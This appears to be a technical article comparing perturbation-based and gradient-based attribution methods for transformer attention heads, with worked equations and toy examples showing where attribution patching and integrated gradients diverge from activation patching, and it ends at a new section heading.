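# Faithfulness of perturbation-based and gradient-based attribution in transformer attention

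## What ablation and gradient explanations measure

Attribution assigns each part of a neural network, or each piece of its input, a number for how much it contributed to a particular output. Two families of methods do this for transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. Perturbation methods replace or remove a part, run the model again and record how much the output changes. Gradient methods use derivatives of the output to estimate the effect of a replacement without making one. The two methods can give different results, and inside the attention mechanism the differences are sometimes large. Deciding which to believe requires a fairly exact understanding of what each one measures.

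### One attention head, step by step

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. Each layer adds to these vectors. The running sum at a position, called the residual stream, holds the information that later layers can use. A layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions, and a feedforward block of neurons, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the final vector into one number per vocabulary item, called a logit, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

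The computation inside a head, in the form that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give it, runs as follows. Let $x_j$ be the residual vector at position $j$, and consider what the head adds at position $i$. Multiplying $x_i$ by a learned matrix gives the query $q_i$. Multiplying each $x_j$, for positions up to and including $i$, by two further matrices gives a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The attention score for a pair of positions is the product of query and key, scaled by the length $d_k$ of the key vectors:

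$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

A softmax converts the scores at position $i$ into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, passed through a last learned matrix $W_O$ and added to the residual stream at position $i$:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

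Queries and keys determine which positions the output draws on, and values determine what it takes from them. The difference matters for attribution. When the attention weights are fixed, the head's output is a weighted sum of the values, so it changes in proportion to a change in a value. A change to a query or key passes through the softmax, which is nonlinear and also changes every other weight at that position.

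In an invented example, three positions have scores 2, 1 and 0, which give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If their values are the scalars 4, 1 and 0, and $W_O$ is 1, the head's output is 2.91. Replacing the key at the first position with one that lowers its score from 2 to 0 changes the weights to 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The output falls to 1.42, a drop of 1.48 before rounding.

### Replacing a component

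Ablation is a perturbation that overwrites a component's activation with something uninformative. A component can be a query, key or value, a head's output, a neuron, or the connection between two of these. Researchers differ over what counts as uninformative. Zero is the simplest choice. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the component's average over a dataset slightly more principled, because zero is not a special value for most activations. But averaging can produce a state the model never enters. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats Nanda's example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle and whose mean is the circle's centre. Resample ablation avoids this problem by copying in the component's activation from another prompt, but the result is noisy because it depends on which prompt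 is used. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, averaged over 15 alternative prompts for this reason.

Activation patching is a controlled form of ablation. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and recomputes everything downstream. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies components that handle the landmark, while copying them from an Italian version of the prompt identifies components that handle the language. The method can't detect components that behave identically on both prompts, even if the model depends on them heavily.

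Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the effect of patching a component $n$ as

$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(n \leftarrow n(x^{\text{noise}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}})\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $x^{\text{clean}}$ is the prompt on which the model shows the behaviour, and $x^{\text{noise}}$ is the prompt that supplies the replacement activation. $\mathcal{L}$ is the chosen measure of the output, often the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer. The "do" marks an intervention that sets component $n$'s activation to its value from the run on $x^{\text{noise}}$, regardless of the component's own inputs.

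The formula describes noising, which puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that these are separate questions. If component C switches on only when A and B are both on, noising finds both, because corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. Restoring only one of them has no effect, because the other is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting either one alone does no harm.

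Denoising can also make necessary components look irrelevant. In another of their toy circuits, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that reads the combination raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone repairs the output, because its clean activation already contains the result of every earlier clean step. The head and the two word embeddings look irrelevant under denoising, even though the neuron could not have fired without them. A report that a component "has an effect under patching" is therefore incomplete unless it states the direction of patching.

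For input tokens the corresponding method is leave-one-out. The score of token $i$ is the output on the full text minus the output with that token alone removed:

$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, describe removing a word from the input either by zeroing its embedding or by dropping it. They warn that the result may resemble nothing in the training data, so a fall in probability may be due mostly to the unusual input rather than the missing word. The same concern applies to tests that score an explanation by deleting tokens.

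### Estimating the effect from derivatives

The gradient $\partial f / \partial x_i$ gives the rate at which the output changes as $x_i$ changes, for very small changes around its present value. Since $x_i$ is usually a vector, practitioners often report the gradient's length as a single score. Gradient times input multiplies the two instead:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \cdot x_i$$

Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity, which is how much the model's output changes when the input at a position changes, from saliency, which is how much the actual input vector at that position contributed to the output. A model may be highly sensitive to a position even when the vector there contributed little.

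Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, carries the idea over to internal components and puts the difference between two prompts where the input stood. In Kramár and colleagues' notation:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x^{\text{noise}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}}))}{\partial n}\right|_{n = n(x^{\text{clean}})}$$

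This is the first term of a Taylor expansion of $I(n)$, the intended change multiplied by the slope at the starting point. Kramár and colleagues take the slope on the clean run to estimate the effect of noising, while Nanda's original version takes it on the corrupted run to estimate the effect of denoising. In the three-position example above, with the score as the component, the slope of the output is 0.73 at a score of 2. The intended change is −2, so the estimate is −1.46, within 2 per cent of the true change of −1.48. The estimate becomes inaccurate once the weight saturates, meaning it is so close to 0 or 1 that small changes in the score hardly move it.

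Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, is a response to flat slopes of this kind. Their illustration is a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a pure gradient method gives $x$ no credit, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 plainly produced the output. The remedy is to choose a baseline $x'$, walk in a straight line from it to the actual input, and average the gradients met on the way:

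$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half. Multiplying the average slope of 1/2 by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1. In general, the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

Integrated gradients can also be applied to a model's internal activations. The baseline is a component's activation on the noise prompt, and that component alone moves to its clean value while the rest of the model is recomputed at each step. Completeness then guarantees that the attributions over the component's coordinates sum to the exact patching effect with the sign reversed. But each component needs its own path, which gives up most of the speed that made gradients attractive.

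Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is always the smaller along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the orders, gives each input one half. Leave-one-out gives each input 1, since returning either to zero brings the output to zero, so its scores add up to twice the output. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the first two answers somewhat subjective. They prove that, among methods that integrate along a single path, only the one that uses the straight line always treats interchangeable variables alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026)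 counts several such proofs in favour of integrated gradients, but notes that each fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

### A finite change against a slope

A perturbation measures the effect of a finite change to a chosen state, while a gradient measures the slope at the model's current state. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls these global and local attribution, respectively. It classes gradient times input as global because multiplying the slope by the input estimates the effect of a whole step away from a baseline. Attribution patching likewise estimates a global effect from a local gradient, and the estimate is accurate to the extent that the model is close to linear between the original activation and the one patched in.

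*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that, under its definitions, a map with one score per input feature cannot in general both reflect the model's local linear behaviour and satisfy completeness. A better gradient method would not resolve this conflict if it still produced only one score per input feature.

Whether ablation or gradients are more useful depends on the user's question. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that people usually want to know what would happen if a feature were absent or substantially different, and that a gradient can show this only if the model is roughly linear over that range. Ordinary training does not encourage such linearity, and users of a finished model may be unable to check for it. The paper criticizes perturbation about as strongly, because zero vectors,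 random tokens and arbitrary masks put the model in states it never met in training, so the measured effect may come from extrapolation. Madsen and colleagues have an interest in this diagnosis because they are presenting a model trained to avoid both problems, but their argument does not depend on that model. Gradients avoid unfamiliar states but provide direct evidence only about the model's present state.

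### What each method costs

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every component on every pair of prompts. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass, then a subtraction and a multiplication to score each component. Nanda compares the two for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads. On a 100-token prompt, patching each head at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, making it about 30,000 times faster. Nanda concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, because a sensible experimenter would patch whole layers first and subdivide only those that matter. Even with this shortcut, activation patching may be impractical for neurons, because Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the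 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt. Integrated gradients needs more compute than attribution patching but less than exhaustive activation patching, with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations for all input features together. Leave-one-out takes one forward pass per token and one for the intact text.

The compute each method needs shapes how people use it. Kramár and colleagues propose ranking all components by their attribution patching estimates, then running real patching on those at the top. This second stage catches unimportant components with inflated scores. It can't catch false negatives, which are components that matter by the chosen reference but score near zero, because they are never selected for real patching. For this reason, Nanda regards false negatives as the more serious failing in an exploratory tool.

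### Faithful to what?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to people. They warn that when a model predicts a defendant will reoffend, a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of the prediction is worse off than with no explanation.

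No one can directly observe a model's true reasoning process to check an explanation against it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that human judges cannot supply the right answer either, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Every test therefore measures something observable and relies on an assumption about how it relates to the model's reasoning. Tests that erase highly ranked tokens, for instance, rely on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, which Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. They also expect every explanation method to fail in some cases, since an explanation simplifies the model, so they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of judging a method simply faithful or unfaithful.

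Madsen and colleagues define an attribution's faithfulness relative to a given model, a stated family of interventions and a tolerance. The change the attribution predicts must match the change observed when someone carries out the intervention, to within that tolerance. The interventions must also produce states that training prepared the model to handle.

Activation patching is the usual reference for internal components. Kramár and colleagues treat its result, $I(n)$, as the truth that attribution patching approximates, which lets them measure error rates. This is reasonable because patching measures an actual change in the model. But $I(n)$ is the individual effect, the change in output when one component is altered and all the others are left to respond. Other effects can differ from it completely.

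### Individual, joint and direct effects

Suppose Ana and Ben are both holding a door shut against a strong wind, and either could do it alone. If only one of them leaves, the door stays shut, so each has an individual effect of zero. If both leave, the door blows open, so their joint effect is large. Mueller calls this overdetermination and gives the example of two rocks hitting a bottle at the same moment.

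In another version of the story, Ana holds the door shut while Ben stands by, ready to step in if she lets go. Removing Ana still leaves the door shut, because Ben takes over. But if someone stops Ben from moving and then removes Ana, the door opens. That change is Ana's direct effect, which is the change in outcome when she is removed and everyone else stays exactly as they were.

| | Both lean on the door | Ana leans, Ben stands by |
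|---|---|---|
| Individual effect of removing Ana | none | none |
| Direct effect of removing Ana, with Ben held as he was | none | door opens |
| Joint effect of removing both | door opens | door opens |

McGrath and colleagues give the definitions for a network. Let $Y$ be the output, $Z$ the altered component with new activation $z'$, and $M$ all the other components, whose activations in the undisturbed run are $m$:

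$$\text{individual effect} = Y(\mathrm{do}(Z = z')) - Y$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(\mathrm{do}(Z = z',\, M = m)) - Y$$

Kramár and colleagues call the individual effect the total effect, while Mueller calls the change measured by patching an indirect effect, so the terms vary between papers. For the joint effect, Kramár and colleagues replace $n$ in the patching formula with a set of components. A component has a direct effect only if it adds to the residual stream at the position where the model makes its prediction. Queries and keys affect the stream only through the attention weights, so by this strict definition they have no direct effect.

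Mueller noted in 2024 that researchers had found backup components in language models that take over when another component is removed, but had not yet demonstrated pure overdetermination in large models. More often, causes in a network add up, so removing any one of them has some visible effect. Testing every combination is impractical because the 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL form 719,400 pairs, before counting triples or treating each head separately at each position.

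Attribution patching doesn't solve the problem of measuring joint effects, because its linear estimate for several components in one layer is the sum of their separate estimates. When either of two components is enough to preserve the output, activation patching finds no effect from changing just one. If attribution patching also scores each component at zero, it has no false negatives relative to activation patching, but it misses the effect of changing both together.

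## What the mathematics of an attention head predicts

The equations of a single attention head are enough to show how a query or key can matter to the output and still receive an attribution near zero. They also show which errors occur only with gradients and which also occur with patching. Most of the argument uses the derivative of the output with respect to an attention score.

### The gradient of an attention score

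Take one position that is gathering information from the others and leave out its index, so that $s_j$ is its attention score for position $j$ and $a_j$ is the resulting weight. Let $f$ be the measured output, and define

$$g_k = \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}$$

as the rate at which the output rises when position $k$ receives more weight and the other weights stay as they are. In the attention examples below, $f$ is simply the head's own output, the values are single numbers and $W_O$ is 1, so $g_k$ is just the value $v_k$.

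Raising one score increases the weight at that position and takes weight away from every other position. The softmax has the derivatives

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_j} = a_j(1 - a_j), \qquad \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial s_j} = -a_k a_j \quad (k \neq j)$$

and the chain rule adds up the consequences for the output:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_j} = g_j\, a_j (1 - a_j) - \sum_{k \neq j} g_k\, a_k a_j$$

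Because the weights sum to one, $1 - a_j$ is the sum of all the other weights. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, make this substitution and obtain

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_j} = a_j \sum_{k \neq j} a_k (g_j - g_k)$$

(Their paper uses $a$ for scores and $s$ for weights, the reverse of the equations here.) The sum equals $g_j$ minus the attention-weighted average of all the $g_k$. A score gradient is therefore positive when position $j$ contributes more than this average and negative when it contributes less, even if its own contribution is large and helpful.

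The formula gives a small result when the weight $a_j$ is close to 0. It also does so when $a_j$ is close to 1, because the other weights $a_k$ in the sum are then tiny, and when the positions that hold the weight all contribute about the same, because the differences $g_j - g_k$ are then close to 0.

Queries and keys inherit the problem, because the gradient reaches them only through the scores:

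$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial q} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_j}\, k_j, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial k_j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_j}\, q$$

The second equation covers one attending position. Later positions also attend to the same key, so the key's full gradient includes a similar term for each of them. The problem does not affect values within their own head, because a change to a value does not pass through that head's softmax.

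### Saturated weights

Suppose a head attends to two positions with values 1 and 0 and scores 8 and 0. The first position has a weight of 0.9997, which is also the head's output. On a second prompt, the first score is −2. Patching that score into the first run lowers the output to 0.119, a change of −0.880. The gradient at the original score is $0.9997 \times 0.0003$, or about 0.000335. Multiplying it by the score change of −10 gives an estimate of −0.0034, which is about 260 times too small.

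The same curve describes any head in which a single score varies. With all the other scores fixed, the softmax reduces to

$$a_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_j - c)}}, \qquad c = \log \sum_{m \neq j} e^{s_m}$$

which is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep near $s_j = c$ and flat far from it. Kramár and colleagues point out that a straight-line estimate is particularly poor when one or both ends of the patch lie on a flat part. In the example only one end does, and the direction of the estimate then matters a great deal. Starting from the corrupted score of −2, the slope is 0.105 and the estimate for restoring the original score is +1.05, against a true change of +0.880. That is an overestimate of 19 per cent, which would do little harm in a search for important components. If the two scores were 8 and −8, both directions would fail, each with an estimate of about 0.005 for a true change of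 0.999.

Saturation also causes the gradient to underestimate the effect of positions that the head ignores on the clean prompt but would attend to after the patch. Raising a position's score by $\Delta$ multiplies the ratio of its weight to the combined weight of the other positions by $e^\Delta$. A position with a small weight $\alpha$ therefore needs a rise of about $\log(1/\alpha)$ to hold half the attention, which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. A rise of 10 takes that weight to 0.96, while the gradient predicts an increase of only 0.01.

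*DeCo-Attention* (2026) gives a rough limit on where the linear estimate holds. It concerns attention computed in low-precision arithmetic, where rounding disturbs the scores. If $e_j$ is the change in score $j$ and $\bar{e}$ is the attention-weighted average change, the first-order change in the attention weight $a_j$ is $a_j(e_j - \bar{e})$. The paper treats positions where $|e_j - \bar{e}| > 1$ as outside the linear range.

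In the example with scores 8 and 0, this test singles out the second position. Nearly all the weight is on the first position, so the average change is almost exactly −10, and the first position's change relative to that average is only −0.003. The second position's relative change is +10, although its score did not change and it holds just 0.03 per cent of the attention. The estimate goes wrong because this position's weight grows exponentially relative to the first position's.

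*DeCo-Attention* reports a similar pattern. With queries and keys in a four-bit format, positions outside the linear range held at most 7.1 per cent of the attention weight. Yet the error of the first-order approximation was 5.9 to 28.5 per cent of the output error in the median head, and 68.4 to 97.9 per cent of the pooled output error. These measurements are for rounding errors, and a patch from a different prompt may change the scores much more.

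When one position has nearly all the attention weight, the derivative of every weight with respect to every score is close to zero. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) treats this as a training problem, because the head then gets almost no signal to learn from. In gradient-based attribution, it makes the query and all the keys at a saturated position look unimportant.

Flat regions can also occur outside attention. Some researchers measure a patch's effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far the patched model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed, and because it can't be negative, its slope there is also zero. As *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) notes, a gradient taken on the unpatched clean run is therefore uninformative. Every component scores zero, whatever the state of its attention weights.

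Integrated gradients handles saturation well when only one score changes. Splitting the path from −2 to 8 into five equal steps and taking the gradient at the middle of each gives a total of 0.892, close to the true 0.880. Most of that total comes from the steep part of the curve near zero. Kramár and colleagues' remedy requires less computation. It recomputes the softmax exactly and uses gradients only for what follows it.

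### Paths that nearly cancel

Gradient-based attribution can also miss a component when none of its attention weights are saturated. Kramár and colleagues describe a component whose direct and indirect effects on the output have opposite signs. Suppose that patching it changes the output by +1.00 directly and by −0.90 through later layers, so its individual effect is +0.10. If the gradient estimate is correct for the direct effect but is −0.99 for the indirect effect, the estimated individual effect is +0.01.

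An error of 10 per cent in one part has removed 90 per cent of the total. In general, write $D$ for the direct effect, $N$ for the indirect effect and $\varepsilon$ for the proportional error in $N$. The proportional error in the sum is

$$\frac{\varepsilon N}{D + N}$$

With these numbers, $N$ is nine times the size of the sum, so a percentage error in $N$ becomes nine times as large in the sum. If the indirect effect were −0.80 instead, the same 10 per cent error would give a total of 0.12 rather than the true 0.20, which most searches would tolerate. The error can also inflate the total, as when an indirect estimate of −0.81 for the original −0.90 gives 0.19, nearly double the true 0.10.

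Very little curvature can produce such an error. Let $t$ run from 0 to 1 as the component moves from its clean activation to its patched one, and suppose the later layers respond with $-0.99t + 0.09t^2$. The slope at $t = 0$ is −0.99, while the full response at $t = 1$ is −0.90. Adding a second-order term would correct the estimate exactly in this example. Kramár and colleagues instead disrupt the cancellation by blocking gradients through one layer at a time.

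Queries and keys have no direct effect under the strict definition, but their effects can split in the same way later in the network. A changed query alters the head's output, which may then reach the logits both through the residual stream alone and through later layers. The same error can occur with neurons, because the arithmetic is not specific to attention.

Patching gives 0.10, which is the correct individual effect but only a tenth of the direct effect of 1.00, because later layers compensate for the rest. Gradient error then reduces the gradient estimate to 0.01, a tenth of the patching result.

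### Attention self-repair

Compensation can happen inside a single head too. If two positions receive nearly all the attention and carry the same information, lowering the score of one shifts attention weight to the other, and the output hardly changes. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and prove that it makes the score gradient small even when the output depends strongly on the attention weights.

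Choose a small threshold $\varepsilon$, and let $S$ be the set of positions whose weight exceeds it. Assume that all positions in $S$ contribute equally, so that $g_j = g_k$ whenever both belong to $S$. The proposition states that for every $j$ in $S$,

$$\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_j}\right| \le \varepsilon\, a_j \sum_{k \notin S} |g_j - g_k|$$

The proof splits the sum in the score gradient into two parts:

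$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_j} = a_j \left( \sum_{k \in S,\, k \neq j} a_k (g_j - g_k) + \sum_{k \notin S} a_k (g_j - g_k) \right)$$

Every term in the first part is zero by assumption. In the second part no weight $a_k$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, so the size of that part is at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the differences. Multiplying by $a_j$ gives the bound.

The assumption is weaker than requiring identical value vectors, because two values may differ in ways that do not affect $f$. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that contributions in a real model will be close but rarely identical, so the gradient becomes small but not zero.

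The number of positions outside $S$ also matters. Suppose two positions have a weight of 0.05 each and contribute 1, while a thousand others have a weight of 0.0009 each and contribute 0. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, only the first two belong to $S$, and they satisfy the assumption. But the others together receive 90 per cent of the attention, and the gradient for each of the first two is $0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.045$, close to the largest possible value for a weight of 0.05. The gradient is close to zero only if the total weight on positions that contribute differently is small. In a long prompt, that total can be large even when each such position has a negligible weight.

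#### A head with three positions

Let the query be 5 and the three keys 1, 1 and 0, with $d_k = 1$. The scores are then 5, 5 and 0, and the weights are 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003. With values of 1, 1 and 0, the head's output is 0.997.

Setting the first key to zero lowers its score to 0. The first position's weight falls to 0.007, but the second position's weight rises to 0.987, and the output changes by only −0.003. Setting the second key to zero changes the output by the same amount. Setting both to zero gives each of the three positions a weight of one third and changes the output by −0.330, which is fifty times the sum of the two separate changes.

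Unlike either key, the query enters every score, so setting it to zero lowers both high scores at once and changes the output by −0.330. Patching the query therefore reveals an effect that patching either key alone does not, although the query and the keys are parts of the same calculation.

Attribution patching does not find the effect for either the keys or the query. The gradient of the output with respect to each high score is $0.498 \times 0.003$, or about 0.0017. Multiplying this by −5 gives −0.008 for each key, which is larger in magnitude than the true individual effect of −0.003. For the query, the two contributions add up to −0.017, about a twentieth of the true effect. Relative to patching, the query is a false negative but the keys are not, because patching either key alone also has little effect. Only a test that removes both keys would show their joint effect.

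Grouping the two positions explains this. Since they have the same value, the output depends only on their combined weight, and together they behave like one position with a score of

$$\log(e^5 + e^5) = 5.69$$

competing against a score of 0. Neither position is saturated alone, but the pair is. Zeroing one key lowers the combined score only to 5.01, which is still on the flat part of the sigmoid. Zeroing the query or both keys lowers it to 0.69, where the curve is steep. Recomputing the softmax would repair the estimate for the query, giving −0.330, but for each key it would return the same −0.003 as patching.

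Edin and colleagues compare self-repair to an OR gate, in which either input is enough to produce the output. The two keys behave similarly. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that denoising works better than noising for such gates. If both keys start at zero and the query is intact, restoring either key raises the output by 0.327, nearly as much as restoring both.

The choice of replacement changes the joint effect more than the separate effects. A masked position receives no attention. Masking one of the two attended positions still lowers the head's output by only 0.003, but masking both sends all the attention to the third position and lowers the output by 0.997, three times as much as setting both scores to zero.

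Near matches cause a different problem. If the second value is changed from 1 to 0.8 with everything else unchanged, setting the first key to zero lowers the output by 0.101, but setting the second key to zero raises it by 0.095, because the second position was drawing attention away from the first, which has a slightly higher value. Setting both to zero lowers the output by 0.297. Judged by patching it alone, the second key would seem to work against the output, even though its position supplies nearly half of it. The gradient has the same sign, as expected, because it depends on how the position's value compares with the average.

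Whether these small individual effects count as errors depends on which effect we want to estimate. Edin and colleagues argue that we should estimate the joint effect when a perturbation would change several interacting scores, and the individual effect otherwise. They admit that it is hard to tell which scores will change together for components in early layers, because the number of routes grows exponentially with depth. Their method, which uses a softmax with a raised temperature in the backward pass, assumes that interacting scores always change together.

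### Counting a product twice

Gradients can also overstate importance. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, and both may depend on the same earlier signal. Edin and colleagues take a single number $X = 3$ with weights $W_Q = 4$ and $W_K = 5$. The query is then 12, the key is 15, and their product is 180. Replacing $X$ with zero removes the whole 180. The product rule gives the gradient as

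$$\frac{\partial (QK)}{\partial X} = W_Q K + Q W_K = 4 \cdot 15 + 12 \cdot 5 = 120$$

Multiplying by 3 gives an estimated contribution of 360, exactly twice the truth.

The first term measures the effect of $X$ through the query while the key stays at 15, and the second measures its effect through the key while the query stays at 12. Each term equals the full 180, because the product falls to zero when either factor does. The gradient adds the two terms to get 360, although removing $X$ lowers the product by only 180.

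A query and key that depend on each other act like the inputs to an AND gate. Removing either one has the full effect, so their separate effects add up to more than their joint effect. In attention self-repair, two keys can replace each other, so their separate effects add up to less than their joint effect. Reading separate scores as shares of the output therefore gives too much credit to the query and key in the first case and too little to the two keys in the second.

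The cross term in a second-order expansion has opposite signs for the product and for the two keys in the three-position head. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) identifies this term as the extra contribution of joint patches. For the product, it is $(-12) \times (-15) = +180$, and adding it to the two separate effects of −180 each gives the correct joint effect of −180. For the two keys, the cross term between their scores is −0.042. This has the right sign, but the true gap between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is −0.323. A second-order expansion is exact for a product of two factors but inaccurate for a softmax when the changes in the scores are this large.

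Denoising fails with AND gates. If both query and key start at zero, restoring one leaves the product at zero. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes how this affects a greedy search that tests parts one by one and discards any whose restoration doesn't change the output. Restoring the first part has no effect, so the search discards it but leaves it restored. Restoring the second part then changes the output, so the search keeps only that part. Which part it keeps therefore depends on the order of testing.

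The gradient at the corrupted end also fails. At $X = 0$ both the query and the key are zero, so the slope of their product is zero, and the estimated effect of restoring $X$ is 0 instead of 180. The estimate is therefore either twice the true effect or zero, depending on whether the experimenter takes the derivative at the clean or the corrupted end.

Taking the gradient halfway through the change solves this particular problem. At $X = 1.5$ the gradient is 60, and $60 \times 3$ is 180. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove more generally that, for patches that replace a model's entire state at a location, a gradient at the midpoint of the change cancels the second-order error, leaving only errors of third order and above. The midpoint estimate can still be inaccurate under saturation. In the example where a score falls from 8 to −2, the gradient at the midpoint score of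 3 gives an estimate of −0.45, about half of the true −0.88.

Edin and colleagues instead halve the gradient wherever two factors multiply. This gives the correct 180 when the replacement is zero and both factors depend fully on the component. But if $X$ falls only from 3 to 2, the true change is 100, while the ordinary gradient predicts 120 and the halved one predicts 60. If a component feeds only the query, the ordinary gradient is exact, so halving it introduces an error. Edin and colleagues call the correction an oversimplification because one component's output may contribute more to the query than to the key.

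Double counting does not offset self-repair when both occur. In the three-position head, suppose one earlier signal scales the query and the keys together, so that removing it sets all of them to zero. The true effect is still −0.330. The gradient counts the signal once through the query and once through the keys, which doubles the estimate from −0.017 to −0.033, still only a tenth of the true effect.

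### One component's path or a shared one

Integrated gradients corrects saturation and double counting. Whether it also helps with self-repair depends on which quantities vary along the integration path.

Integrating the gradient along a path gives the difference in output between its two ends, a property called completeness. If one component moves along its own path while everything else keeps its value from the clean run, its total attribution therefore equals its patching effect with the sign reversed. An exact integral can't detect anything that patching the component alone would miss. In the three-position head, it gives 0.003 for each key and 0.330 for the query.

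Zhang and Wang use this equality when they treat integrated gradients on one head at a time as the upper limit on accuracy, with activation patching as the ground truth. This is a reasonable standard for an approximation to patching, but a method that reaches the limit still has the same problem with self-repair that patching has.

Now let both high scores rise together from 0 to 5. At each point $u$ along this path, the gradient for either score is its own weight times the weight of the third position:

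$$\int_0^5 \frac{e^u}{(2e^u + 1)^2}\, du = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{3} - \frac{1}{2e^5 + 1}\right) = 0.165$$

Each key receives 0.165, so the two attributions sum to the joint effect of 0.330. The path works because it begins where neither key can substitute for the other, so the early gradients are large. The opposite happens with Edin and colleagues' product, where moving the query and key together gives each 90, half its individual effect of 180.

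The equal split follows from completeness and from treating interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that four conditions single out integrated gradients: completeness, linearity, zero credit for irrelevant inputs, and symmetric monotonicity, which concerns how the method treats interchangeable inputs. It also reports that later work found counterexamples to uniqueness claims in the original integrated gradients paper. Such results justify a convention for dividing credit, but they can't show that each key produced half the effect, since in this head either key could produce nearly all of it.

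The shares also depend on which other components change. If the query rises from 0 to 5 while both keys rise from 0 to 1, the query receives 0.165, half of its own patching effect, and each key receives 0.082. The table gives the size of the drop in output that each method assigns when the replacement is zero.

| Component | Patching it alone | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, own path | Integrated gradients, both keys move | Integrated gradients, query and both keys move |
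|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First key | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.165 | 0.082 |
| Second key | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.165 | 0.082 |
| Query | 0.330 | 0.017 | 0.330 | not moved | 0.165 |

Zhang and Wang calculate that, with ten steps per path, giving each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B its own path takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, while moving everything together along a shared path takes ten. They warn that the shared path measures something different, because it mixes a component's own effect with its interactions.

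To address zero gradients, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduced edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, a version of this approach for the connections between components. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, distinguishes two ways of running it. One interpolates the activations separately for each layer. The other interpolates only the input embeddings and computes all later activations from them, so it needs just one path for the whole model.

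In the second version, one of two interchangeable keys may approach its clean value before the other, because moving the embeddings in a straight line can move the internal activations along a curve. In the extreme case, the first key finishes moving before the second starts, and the first receives an attribution of 0.327 and the second 0.003. The total is still 0.330, but a researcher who looked only at the second key would again conclude that it hardly matters.

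## Experiments that patch one component at a time

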